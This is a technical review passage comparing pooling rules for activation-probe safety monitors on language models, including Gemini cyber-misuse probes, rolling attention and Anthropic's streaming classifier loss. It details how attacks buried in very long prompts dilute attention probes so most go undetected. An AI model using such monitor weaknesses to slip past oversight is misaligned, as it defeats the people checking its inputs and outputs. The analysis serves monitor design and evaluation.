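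Choosing by hand which tokens to pool does part of what a learned query does. The high-stakes probes in the later study skipped the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training text and were the same in both classes, so including them diluted the average. If their activations carried no information about the label, they would shrink the difference between the class averages by 53%. An attention probe can learn to ignore such tokens, but a designer who knows about them can remove them before averaging. Some of the apparent advantage of learned weights over the mean will therefore depend on how carefully the designer chose which tokens to average.

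### One head or several

Most of these comparisons used a single head, and EleutherAI's results suggest this may understate what attention can do. On the MOSAIC datasets, its single-head probes had mixed results against the mean, but its eight-head probes beat the mean on most of them. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight, so each further head added less.

The number of classes in a task may explain part of the gain from extra heads. A head has one query, so it gives each token the same weight for every class it predicts, which may be enough when there are only two classes. EleutherAI's datasets include Banking77, a collection of banking questions in 77 categories, where the words that identify a question about a lost card differ from those that identify one about exchange rates. With several heads, different groups of classes can draw on different tokens.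 If this is the main reason for the gain, extra heads should help less with the yes-or-no questions of a misuse monitor. EleutherAI plots accuracy for each dataset and marks the number of classes by colour, but does not analyse how the effect of heads varies with the number of classes.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues on texts of ordinary length, using more than ten heads helped little. Probes that take each head's highest token score instead of a softmax average had a median AUROC of 0.979 with either ten or twenty heads. A variant that uses short moving windows had a median of 0.979 with ten heads and 0.978 with twenty. All of the tasks were binary.

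### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Kramár and colleagues ran these tests to check whether the designs they had built for detecting cyber misuse with Gemini would work elsewhere. They took binary tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, used the base version of Gemma-2 9B and trained each design 100 times per dataset. The table shows the median AUROC for their ten-head attention probe, the logistic regression from the earlier paper, and a linear probe they trained themselves.

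| Task | Ten-head attention | Logistic regression | Their own linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the description short? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| News: technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News: entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
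| Commonsense morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Median over tasks | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.81 |

The accompanying text gives slightly different medians, 0.975 for attention and 0.944 for logistic regression. It refers to twelve datasets, while the table lists nine, which might explain the difference. The gap between the two probes is about 0.03 in both the text and the table.

Much of the evidence for attention comes from one task, commonsense morality, where the attention probe beats logistic regression by 0.11. On the other eight tasks its lead ranges from 0 to 0.04. Kramár and colleagues compare their 0.94 on commonsense morality with 0.86 in the earlier paper, and suggest that the network layers they place before the attention heads may explain the difference. This implies that the 0.86 came from a plain attention probe. If so, learned weights account for about 0.03 of the 0.11 lead, and the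 extra layers for most of the rest.

Eight other nonlinear probes, including the ones built for long inputs and two produced by an automated search, had medians between 0.970 and 0.983, so how such a probe combined its tokens mattered little on these tasks. The comparison doesn't include a probe with the extra layers and a plain mean, which would show how much the layers contribute by themselves.

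Kramár and colleagues also do not state which token positions the logistic regression reads, so it is unclear which fixed rule it represents. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in most of their experiments, so the 0.951 probably belongs to a last-token probe. If so, the table provides little evidence about how attention compares with a well-trained mean probe.

The third column shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate a probe's gain. The attention probe's gain would be 0.17 instead of 0.03 if it were measured against Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe. They attribute that probe's weak performance to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many parameters, and they use the logistic regression as their reference for linear methods.

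Their figures on repeated training support this explanation. Training a linear probe with a penalty on large weights is a convex problem with a single best solution, so runs that differ only in their starting values should end in the same place if they continue long enough. Yet picking the best of 100 runs raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.014, the largest gain of any design, compared with 0.007 for the ten-head attention probe. This suggests that many of the linear runs stopped before reaching that solution. The low learning rate may be one cause. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at their listed rate of 0.0001 can move a weight by only about 0.1. In a network with several layers these small changes multiply, but a linear probe has only one layer.

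Pooling may also have contributed. The linear probe elsewhere in their paper averages over tokens. In the table, the linear probe does well on news topics, where signs of the topic appear throughout an article, and badly on the ethics tasks, where the verdict may depend on how a scenario ends. Averaging could produce that pattern even in a well-trained probe. Fitting a mean probe and a last-token probe with the same well-tuned optimiser would separate the effect of pooling from that of training.

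The weak baseline also inflates their estimate that the choice of design matters about ten times as much as the choice of training run. That estimate compares a gap of 0.109 between their best design and the linear probe with an average gain of 0.011 from the best run. Against the logistic regression, the gap is about 0.03, so the ratio is closer to three.

EleutherAI tested the effect of the optimiser by training mean probes with AdamW and then with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose better steps and suits small convex problems. The L-BFGS probes were more accurate. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW mean probe on every dataset and the L-BFGS mean probe on most. McKenzie and colleagues tuned each probe's settings over a grid, but warn that a more thorough search might change the ranking.

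### How much training data the query needs

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to convergence on different-sized subsets of the training data. The mean probe did best on the smaller subsets, and the attention and softmax probes took the lead only once they had enough data.

The attention and softmax probes may need more data than the mean probe because their token weights depend on what they have learned so far. A poor scoring vector in a softmax probe gives extra weight to the wrong tokens, whereas the mean probe averages over all tokens, which cancels some of the noise. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this explanation. The number of parameters alone does not explain the result, because although the attention probe has twice as many as the mean probe, the softmax probe has the same number as the mean probe and also needed more data.

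A designer with few labelled texts from the setting where a probe will be used can still use an attention probe if a larger set of related texts exists. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on the GPT-4o texts and trained them for another 20 epochs on a few samples from the development sets. As few as 32 samples improved both the attention and the softmax probe, and with enough samples both did better than Llama-3.3-70B with a tuned prompt. Probes trained only on the development samples did worse, even when 256 were available.

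### Ranking, alarms and probabilities

Which probe wins can also depend on the measure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports a higher AUROC for the mean probe on the Anthropic chat transcripts, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the attention probe caught 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations and the mean probe 5.1%. On Roleplaying, the mean probe did better at that rate, with 7.8% against 4.9%. These figures are fragile. The transcripts include about 1,490 low-stakes conversations, so the 15 that score highest determine the threshold. Both probes also missed more than 90% of the positive texts at this rate, so better training data should come before a better pooling rule.

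Attention probes may also give less reliable probabilities. For their forecast probes, Sarfati and colleagues tried three forms of pooling at all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and at several points in its reasoning. Attention probes separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were consistently overconfident. A covariance probe separated them equally well and gave much better probabilities. It weights every token equally, as the mean does, but averages products of learned projections instead of the activations.

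They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, if 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.5 and 50 are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1. The covariance probe they chose had an error of 0.044.

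The ranking varied on two other models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the best AUROC, 0.790, while a mean probe had an AUROC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.054. For GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102. The lowest error of any probe on that model was 0.097, so overconfidence was hardly specific to attention there. These results come from different layers and models, so they can't be used to rank the pooling rules.

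Overconfidence matters if an operator reads the score as a probability, but less if the monitor only ranks texts. An operator can use a modest set of labelled examples to correct it after training.

### Which rule suits which task

Averaging over tokens is the natural first choice when the evidence runs through the whole text or labels are scarce, and it often leaves little room for improvement. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained linear probes on averaged activations to predict whether a safety classifier would call a model's answer unsafe. With only 600 training prompts per dataset, AUROC averaged 0.886 over six models on Toxic-chat prompts and 0.965 on BeaverTails prompts, where even perfect token weights could add no more than 0.035.

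The last token is worth trying when the decisive word comes at the end, or when the label depends on how the whole text fits together. The softmax probe suits tasks in which the highest-scoring tokens should count most. The case for an attention probe is strongest when the position of the evidence varies from text to text, thousands of related labelled texts are available, and the designer can use several heads. It is probably stronger still when the task has many classes.

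Differences among well-trained probes are likely to be modest, and differences due to the training texts larger. A mean probe that Bakker and Louizos trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.727 on Toxic-chat, 0.159 lower than the same kind of probe trained on Toxic-chat's own training prompts. When they trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails, the loss was 0.126. In the comparison of high-stakes, deception and sycophancy probes, mean and attention probes differed by at most 0.05 on the three larger test sets.

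## Why do attention probes miss attacks in long inputs, and what fixes it?

The pooling rule matters much more when inputs are far longer than the training texts. Kramár and colleagues trained attention probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected missed 10% of these requests in short prompts and 88% in prompts of around a million tokens, probably because the long prompts contain so many irrelevant tokens that these take almost all of the attention weight. Training on long inputs and pooling over short windows instead of the whole text both worked well as remedies.

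### How many irrelevant tokens a query can outweigh

Suppose that one token in a text of $n$ tokens has a value score of 3 and a query score of $a$. The other $n-1$ tokens each have a value score of −1 and a query score of 0. Their exponentials are all 1, so a single attention head outputs

$$S = \frac{3e^a - (n-1)}{e^a + (n-1)}$$

The output turns negative once the number of irrelevant tokens, $n-1$, exceeds $3e^a$. With $a = 2$, this happens beyond about 22 irrelevant tokens. In a text of 900,000 tokens, $a$ has to be above $\ln 300{,}000$, or about 12.6, to keep the output positive.

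| Tokens in the text | Query score needed for a positive output | Output with $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 200 | 4.2 | −0.86 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | −0.997 |
| 900,000 | 12.6 | −0.99997 |

The required query score rises by only $\ln 10$ (about 2.3) each time the input becomes ten times longer. Taking the mean is the case $a = 0$, so its output turns negative when there are more than three irrelevant tokens.

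But training on short texts does little to push the score up to 12.6. A score a little above 4.2 is enough for a 200-token text, and once the probe classifies its training texts confidently, the updates to the query shrink towards zero.

Real texts differ from this example in two ways, which have opposite effects on the required score. An attack usually covers many tokens, and if 50 tokens carry the evidence instead of one, the required score falls by $\ln 50$, from 12.6 to 8.7. But irrelevant tokens don't all have a query score of 0. If their scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the average of their exponentials is $e^2$, so they take 7.4 times as much weight and the required score rises by 2.

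Length alone does not cause dilution. Repeating an entire text multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax average by the same factor, so the average stays the same. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, prove this for attention in general, although their experiments mostly concern models of networks that change over time. A long prompt consisting only of copies of an attack would therefore get about the same score as the attack alone, provided the language model's activations stayed similar.

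Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effect of dilution from that of length in safety classifiers that are themselves language models. They tested 13 of these classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text, at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, and for comparison filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage. The share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text and from 85% to 68% with copies, so length had some effect of its own, but dilution had a larger one. Accuracy on safe inputs dropped by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

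These classifiers have many layers of attention, so the result does not apply directly to a probe with one pooling step. But it raises the possibility that the language model loses some evidence before the probe reads it, in which case no pooling rule could recover it.

### The experiment on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to monitor prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns. The results below are for whichever of each design's 100 runs did best on the validation set.

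Kramár and colleagues made long harmless prompts by adding related GitHub repositories to users' coding requests until each prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The test set has 812 long harmless prompts and apparently 231 long attacks, since almost all the published miss rates are exact multiples of 1/231. The paper's dataset table lists many more attacks, but it includes those the researchers removed because they overlapped with the training data.

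On that reading, the attention probe missed 203 of the 231 long attacks, and the mean probe, a linear probe that averages over tokens, missed 229. The attention probe raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts, and the mean probe raised four. Dilution would produce this pattern of many misses and few false alarms, because an average over 900,000 tokens stays close to the usual value for source code whether or not the prompt contains an attack.

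The total test error understates the problem with long attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic have ten times the weight of missed attacks, and the published totals match a calculation that first averages the error rates for each kind of mistake. Under that calculation, with two sets of ordinary traffic and five sets of attacks, one percentage point of false alarms on long ordinary prompts adds as much to the total error as 25 points of missed long attacks. The attention probe's total error is therefore only 3.53%, and missed long attacks contribute about 1.5 points of that.

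The weighting makes sense for a monitor that checks huge numbers of harmless prompts. But two probes with similar totals can differ greatly in how many attacks they miss, so the rates for long attacks and long harmless prompts need to be read separately.

### Taking maxima instead of averages

Kramár and colleagues' first new design, MultiMax, has no query. It passes each activation through the same small network as their attention probe, which gives a vector $y_j$ for each token. Each head scores all the tokens with its value vector and keeps only the highest score. The probe then adds the scores from all the heads:

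$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Like the maximum rule for linear probes, MultiMax avoids dilution but can raise a false alarm because of a single token. This risk grows with length, because a longer text has more tokens that could get a spuriously high score from each head. Suppose that each irrelevant token independently has one chance in a million of setting off an alarm. A text of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the risk would still grow with length, but by less.

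Summing several heads can make this worse. If a head's scores for irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and about 4.8 over 900,000. With ten heads, the total for a harmless text rises by about 16, and the high scores can come from ten unrelated places in the text. A threshold that suits short prompts doesn't include this increase.

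### Attention within short windows

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines attention with the rolling means that McKenzie and colleagues had used. Its full name is the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, or rolling attention for short. Each head computes query and value scores as usual, but takes the softmax average over a window of ten tokens:

$$m_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

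The window moves through the text one token at a time. Each head keeps the largest window average $m_t$, and the probe adds the results from its ten heads. Since each window has only ten tokens, the probe can score a text as it arrives, storing only the scores in the current window and the highest average so far.

In this design, a relevant token shares attention weight with at most nine others. With the numbers from the dilution example, any query score above $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) gives a positive output, however long the text is. A query score of 2 gives an output of 0.80. The query only has to rank tokens within a short stretch of text, which it can learn from short training examples.

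A single odd token also has less influence than in MultiMax, because its neighbours pull the average down. This protection fails if the token has both a high query score and a high value score, because it then gets most of the weight in its window.

### Designs from an automated search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. They gave it the code for an attention probe and let it generate about 2,500 variants. An early variant was MultiMax with a learned weight added for each head's output.

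The final variant normalises each activation and passes it through a small network, then computes a set of features for each token and a gate for each feature. The gate is always positive because it is the softplus function $\ln(1+e^z)$ of a learned score $z$. The probe multiplies each feature by its gate, finds the highest and lowest values of each gated feature in the text, and reverses the sign of the lowest. It feeds both values into a final weighted sum. Training penalties push weights towards zero and discourage features from duplicating one another.

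The gate performs part of a query's function by determining how much a feature counts at a given token. But the gates do not have to sum to 1, so extra tokens cannot reduce a relevant token's gate. Including the minimum also lets strong evidence of harmlessness at a single token affect the result, which MultiMax does not.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The table shows the error rates Kramár and colleagues report for long attacks, long harmless prompts and short attacks, along with the weighted total over all nine test sets.

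| Classifier | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed short attacks | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention, maxima at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
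| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, maxima at test time | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 7.79% | 1.11% | 9.28% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

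Rolling attention missed about 7 of the 231 long attacks, while plain attention missed 203. Rolling attention also did slightly better on short attacks. The activations in a million-token prompt therefore still contain most of the evidence, and the plain attention probe loses it mainly when it pools them or when the operator applies the threshold.

Probes that take a maximum find nearly all the long attacks, but several raise too many false alarms to be usable. The moving-average linear probe, for example, flags more than one in eight long harmless prompts. It takes a maximum only at test time, so its training doesn't discourage brief high scores that an average would hide.

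The attention probe has the same problem when Kramár and colleagues replace its softmax with maxima at test time. Training with attention barely constrains the value scores of tokens with low query scores, because those tokens hardly affect the output. MultiMax ignores the query, so a high value score on any of these tokens can cause a false alarm. This probably explains much of the 43.97% false alarm rate. The same change affects rolling attention far less, perhaps because its training already includes a maximum over windows, which penalises high-scoring windows anywhere in a harmless text.

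The result for MultiMax with 20 heads is only weak evidence that extra heads accumulate more spurious maxima, because MultiMax results vary greatly from run to run. With ten heads, the median run had a total error of 7.6%, the selected run 5.4% and the best run 2.9%. The 82.14% false alarm rate may partly reflect an unlucky choice of run.

Differences among the leading probes are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the procedure of training 100 probes and selecting one. Rolling attention beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the final AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The resampling does not account for the limited number of test texts. With 231 attacks, a miss rate of 3.03% has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%, which includes the final AlphaEvolve probe's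 rate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest total error in the table, but running it on every prompt costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by sending Flash only the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, so using a full language model does not guarantee good results on long inputs. None of these methods is robust to deliberate evasion, since every classifier tested missed some rewritten attacks.

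### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold?

Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts" and give this as the reason for designing MultiMax. Overtriggering means false alarms, but in their results plain attention raises none on long inputs and misses a great many attacks. In a second set of results, with a lower penalty for missed attacks, it again raises no false alarms and misses 92.21% of long attacks. Right after the overtriggering claim, they explain that maxima prevent dilution, which fits the misses well.

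The error rates depend on the threshold as well as the attention probe's scores, so it is less clear how bad the scores themselves are. The main text lists only short prompts as data for choosing thresholds. If dilution lowers the scores of all long prompts, long attacks could fall below the threshold while still scoring above long harmless prompts.

In the dilution example with 900,000 tokens, a query score of 8 gives the relevant token 0.33% of the weight. The output is −0.987, compared with −1 for a text with no relevant token. The probe misses the attack at a threshold of 0 but catches it at −0.99. The lower threshold would work only if harmless prompts had very similar averages. If their scores varied by a few hundredths, no threshold would separate the attack from them.

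An AUROC computed only on long prompts would distinguish these cases, but Kramár and colleagues do not report one. The same doubt applies to the probes with many false alarms. The 20-head MultiMax probe flags every long attack and 82% of the long harmless prompts, which could happen even if every attack scored higher than every harmless prompt. A separate threshold for long inputs would be the easiest fix, since it needs some labelled long prompts but no new training.

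Choosing a different training run may be another easy fix. Among the 100 plain attention probes, the lowest test error was 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for the selected probe and 2.2% for the best rolling attention run. The 1.8% probe is unlikely to have missed 88% of the long attacks, because those misses alone would account for 1.5 points, leaving only 0.3 for all other errors.

At least one probe trained on short texts therefore seems to have handled long attacks much better than the selected probe, perhaps because its query happened to separate attack tokens more sharply. Short validation prompts can't reliably identify such a run. Picking the run with the lowest test error out of 100 exaggerates how good it is, but a modest validation set of long prompts might find one nearly as good. Rolling attention's clearest advantage is that its typical run is more accurate, with a median error of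 2.7% against 3.8% for plain attention.

The AlphaEvolve designs benefited from long validation data. The main text says the search's score excluded false alarms on long inputs, while an appendix says it included them with a weight of 40. In both descriptions, the score includes long attacks. Kramár and colleagues later retrained the designs' weights on short texts alone, but the search had already favoured designs that worked on long inputs.

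They consider serious contamination unlikely, partly because the AlphaEvolve designs also did well on other tasks with Gemma-2 9B. Plain attention does equally well on those tasks, which use texts of ordinary length, so the results are weak evidence about long inputs. Rolling attention may also have a milder contamination problem, since its designers drew on what they had learned from MultiMax, whose success on long inputs was one of the project's first findings.

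### What training on long inputs costs

An attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.34% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of the long harmless prompts. It has the same form as the probe that missed 88%, so attention pooling can represent a good solution for long texts, but training on short texts does not reliably produce that solution.

The table's comparison with rolling attention is inexact. The rates of 1.34% and 1.17% do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 and 812, so Kramár and colleagues probably tested this probe on a different sample. If the samples differ, the gap between total errors of 2.38% and 2.64% is too small to matter.

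Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because of the volume of data. If each token's activation has 4,096 coordinates stored at two bytes each, the activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7.4 gigabytes, while the single average that a mean probe needs takes up about 8 kilobytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all the long training data in their accelerators' memory, even on large clusters, so they had to load it in parts and write their own data pipeline, which made about five times better use of the hardware than a standard one.

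A 22-fold increase in a small training cost may be acceptable to a developer who needs one final probe, but it is much harder to accept in a large search, such as one over 2,500 variants. Rolling attention avoids this increase and gives a similar result, although developers still need long prompts to test it.

### Evidence from other models and shorter texts

Other studies from 2026 support parts of this account, but on far shorter texts. Fujikawa and Sato tested how well probes detect false statements in answers of different lengths. When they increased Mistral-Nemo's average answer from 237 to 922 tokens, the AUROC lead of max pooling over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points. Max pooling had the highest average AUROC for all three models at both lengths. These results are consistent with averaging diluting the signal, but the study did not include an attention probe of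 the kind used on Gemini.

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) built their own version of MultiMax for Qwen3.5-9B. They inserted documents containing personal information into other documents and cut the result to 2,048 tokens. MultiMax identified all 100 test documents correctly, while a small neural network that read the average activation identified 72% correctly. The two probes read different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

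Zhang and colleagues' own method also scored 100%. It adds a learned vector to the end of the text and processes it with a small transformer layer that the model already has for predicting several tokens ahead. That layer applies softmax attention to the whole document, so the result shows that softmax can find a short passage among 2,000 tokens when the training documents are equally long. They did not test a method trained on short texts on long inputs, the setting where plain attention failed on Gemini.

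Learned weights can do worse than the mean on longer texts. Bakker and Louizos tested attention probes on the answers of several language models, using features designed to let a probe transfer between models. On BeaverTails, the attention probes performed closest to the mean on short answers and substantially worse than it on long ones. Unsafe answers were rare in the training data, so there may have been too few examples to train the query to find the relevant tokens. Balancing the classes and penalising large weights more heavily reduced the gap but did not close it. Bakker and Louizos limit this finding to attention probes that use their transferable features.

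The most relevant test of rolling attention outside Google is *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He, Sel and colleagues compared rolling attention with several other probes on conversations that average about 3,000 tokens. They argue that both softmax weights and maxima let a few technical terms cause false alarms in harmless scientific discussions. Their alternative averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window averages instead of keeping only the highest. They also penalise uneven scores in harmless training texts. This probe did better than every other probe they tried, including rolling attention, on two sets of biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

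Averaging eight windows gives limited protection against isolated terms because the windows overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single token belongs to up to 16 windows, so one very high score can raise all eight windows in the average. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore provide much of the protection. A method that suppresses isolated evidence could also miss a one-line attack in a million tokens of code, and the conversations in He et al. are about 300 times too short to test this.

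## Can a linear probe do as well with a different training loss?

A linear probe can work well without a query if training concentrates on the positions that the probe scores highest. Anthropic trains probes this way to detect conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a 2026 comparison on conversations of about 3,000 tokens, such a probe did better than rolling attention on three models. Anthropic's own tests on recorded attacks only went up to 20,000 tokens, far fewer than the million-token prompts in the Gemini experiments.

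### A probe trained on averages

In its earlier probes, Anthropic kept ordinary training and changed only the pooling. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared the mean, moving-average and suffix probes with classifiers fine-tuned from Claude models of several sizes. Every classifier judged only the user's prompt. The training set had about 70,000 prompts written by Claude 3.5 models, half of which sought information about biological weapons.

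The test set had about 4,000 harmful prompts based on a fixed list of dangerous biology questions. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. Many of the harmless prompts sounded dangerous, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary use.

On the logarithmic version of AUROC, the moving-average and suffix probes scored between two fine-tuned classifiers that need about 2% and 9% of the largest model's computation. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6%. The mean probe differs from the moving-average probe only in how it pools token positions at test time.

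The moving-average probe also worked well as a first filter. Sending only the prompts it found suspicious to the largest classifier reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. But the red-teamers had attacked other models and didn't know about these probes, so the study does not show how well the probes withstand deliberate attempts to evade them.

A drawback of training on averages is that the probe never scores individual tokens during training, and their scores vary much more than averages do. Cunningham and colleagues needed a penalty on large weights that was 100 times stronger than the suffix probe's to keep the token scores stable. The moving-average probe's many false alarms on Gemini may have the same cause.

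### Training on every position

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compute the probe's training loss on the scores it will produce in use. The probe reads an exchange (a user's prompt and the model's response) and gives a new score at each token as the model writes, but each training label applies to a whole exchange.

The probe first computes a linear score for token $j$, $s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$. By default, $x_j$ is one long vector that joins the token's activations from all layers. During training, the probe then averages the scores of the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

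$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1} s_{j-t}$$

The paper calls this step sliding window mean (SWiM) smoothing. Like any rolling mean, it dampens isolated high scores. The training loss compares every smoothed score with the label $y$ of the whole exchange and takes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=M}^{n} u_j \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{s}_j)\big), \qquad u_j = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=M}^{n} e^{\bar{s}_k/\tau}}$$

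Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss at one position and $u_j$ is that position's share of the total. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in their main experiments, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A very high temperature gives every position the same weight.

When deployed, the probe uses no softmax and replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. It then stores only one number between tokens instead of the latest 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the moving average. In a later study that builds on this method, He and colleagues give the newest token a weight of 0.1, which puts 81% of the total weight on the latest 16 tokens.

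### What the weighting does to the training signal

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words, but only one becomes harmful. In a decoder model, the activations for the shared opening are identical, so any probe gives it the same scores in both exchanges. Suppose each exchange has four positions, and the first two are the shared opening. The smoothed scores are −1, −1, 3 and −1 in the harmful exchange, and −1 at every position in the harmless one.

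A score of −1 corresponds to a probability of 0.27. Training raises such a score in the harmful exchange in proportion to 0.73, and lowers it in the harmless exchange in proportion to 0.27. Each change is also multiplied by the position's weight. With $\tau = 1$, the softmax gives the third position of the harmful exchange 95% of the weight and each of the others 1.7%.

| Weighting of the loss | Push from the harmful exchange | Push from the harmless exchange | Effect on each opening score |
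|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.183 up | 0.067 down | Rises |
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.013 up | 0.067 down | Falls |

If the loss weighted all tokens equally, and harmful and harmless exchanges were equally common, training would push the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. With softmax weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless without adding much to the loss when the exchange later turns harmful.

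The weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. A harmless exchange with the scores −1, −1, 3 and −1 would have a loss of 2.91, compared with 0.11 for a harmful exchange with the same scores. Equal weights would give a loss of 1.00 in both cases. The heavier penalty suits a monitor that stops the response as soon as one score crosses the threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reject weighting by the size of the score regardless of sign, because that would penalise the probe for confidently and correctly scoring tokens as harmless before the harm begins.

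The pushes in the table treat the softmax weights as constants. An optimiser that also differentiates through the softmax would produce different pushes. In the harmful exchange, it would push the opening scores slightly down (by 0.008), which helps. But in a harmless exchange with a false alarm at the third position, it would push the other scores up (by 0.040), because raising them draws weight away from the third position. The paper does not specify whether its training differentiates through the softmax.

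Very long training texts can also weaken the signal. A position that scores 3 among 10,000 positions that score −1 gets only 0.5% of the weight. If the other positions score −10, it gets 98%. This dilution can therefore slow training until the probe gives ordinary, harmless text strongly negative scores. It does not affect the score when the probe is in use, because the softmax is applied only during training.

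Other developers of streaming monitors have the same problem with whole-response labels. The probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also weights token losses by confidence, but weights them equally when its token predictions barely differ. The report says that Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers address the problem more directly, by generating several continuations from each token and counting how many are unsafe. This yields finer labels but takes much more computation. *ADTGuard* (2026) treats deriving such labels from whole-response labels alone as an open problem.

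### How the loss differs from a query

The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues also uses its own scores to weight positions, but it averages the scores first and then computes one loss for the text. Anthropic's method computes a loss at each position and then averages the losses. For the scores −1, −1, 3 and −1 at a temperature of 1, averaging the scores first gives a loss of 0.06 if the text is harmful and 2.85 if it is harmless, close to the 0.11 and 2.91 that Anthropic's method gives above. The methods differ more when the probes are used after training, because the softmax probe still averages over the whole text.

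An attention probe uses its separate query during both training and inference, so it can give a token a lot of weight even if that token counts against the label. Anthropic's probe has only one vector, so it cannot learn importance separately from evidence of harm. Once an early passage crosses the threshold, a later sentence cannot cancel the alarm. The benefit is that a million irrelevant tokens cannot lower a high score from one short passage.

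For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 coordinates, an example in the paper, a linear probe of this kind has 188,416 weights, 23 times as many parameters as a single attention head that reads one layer of that width. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

### Tests on recorded attacks

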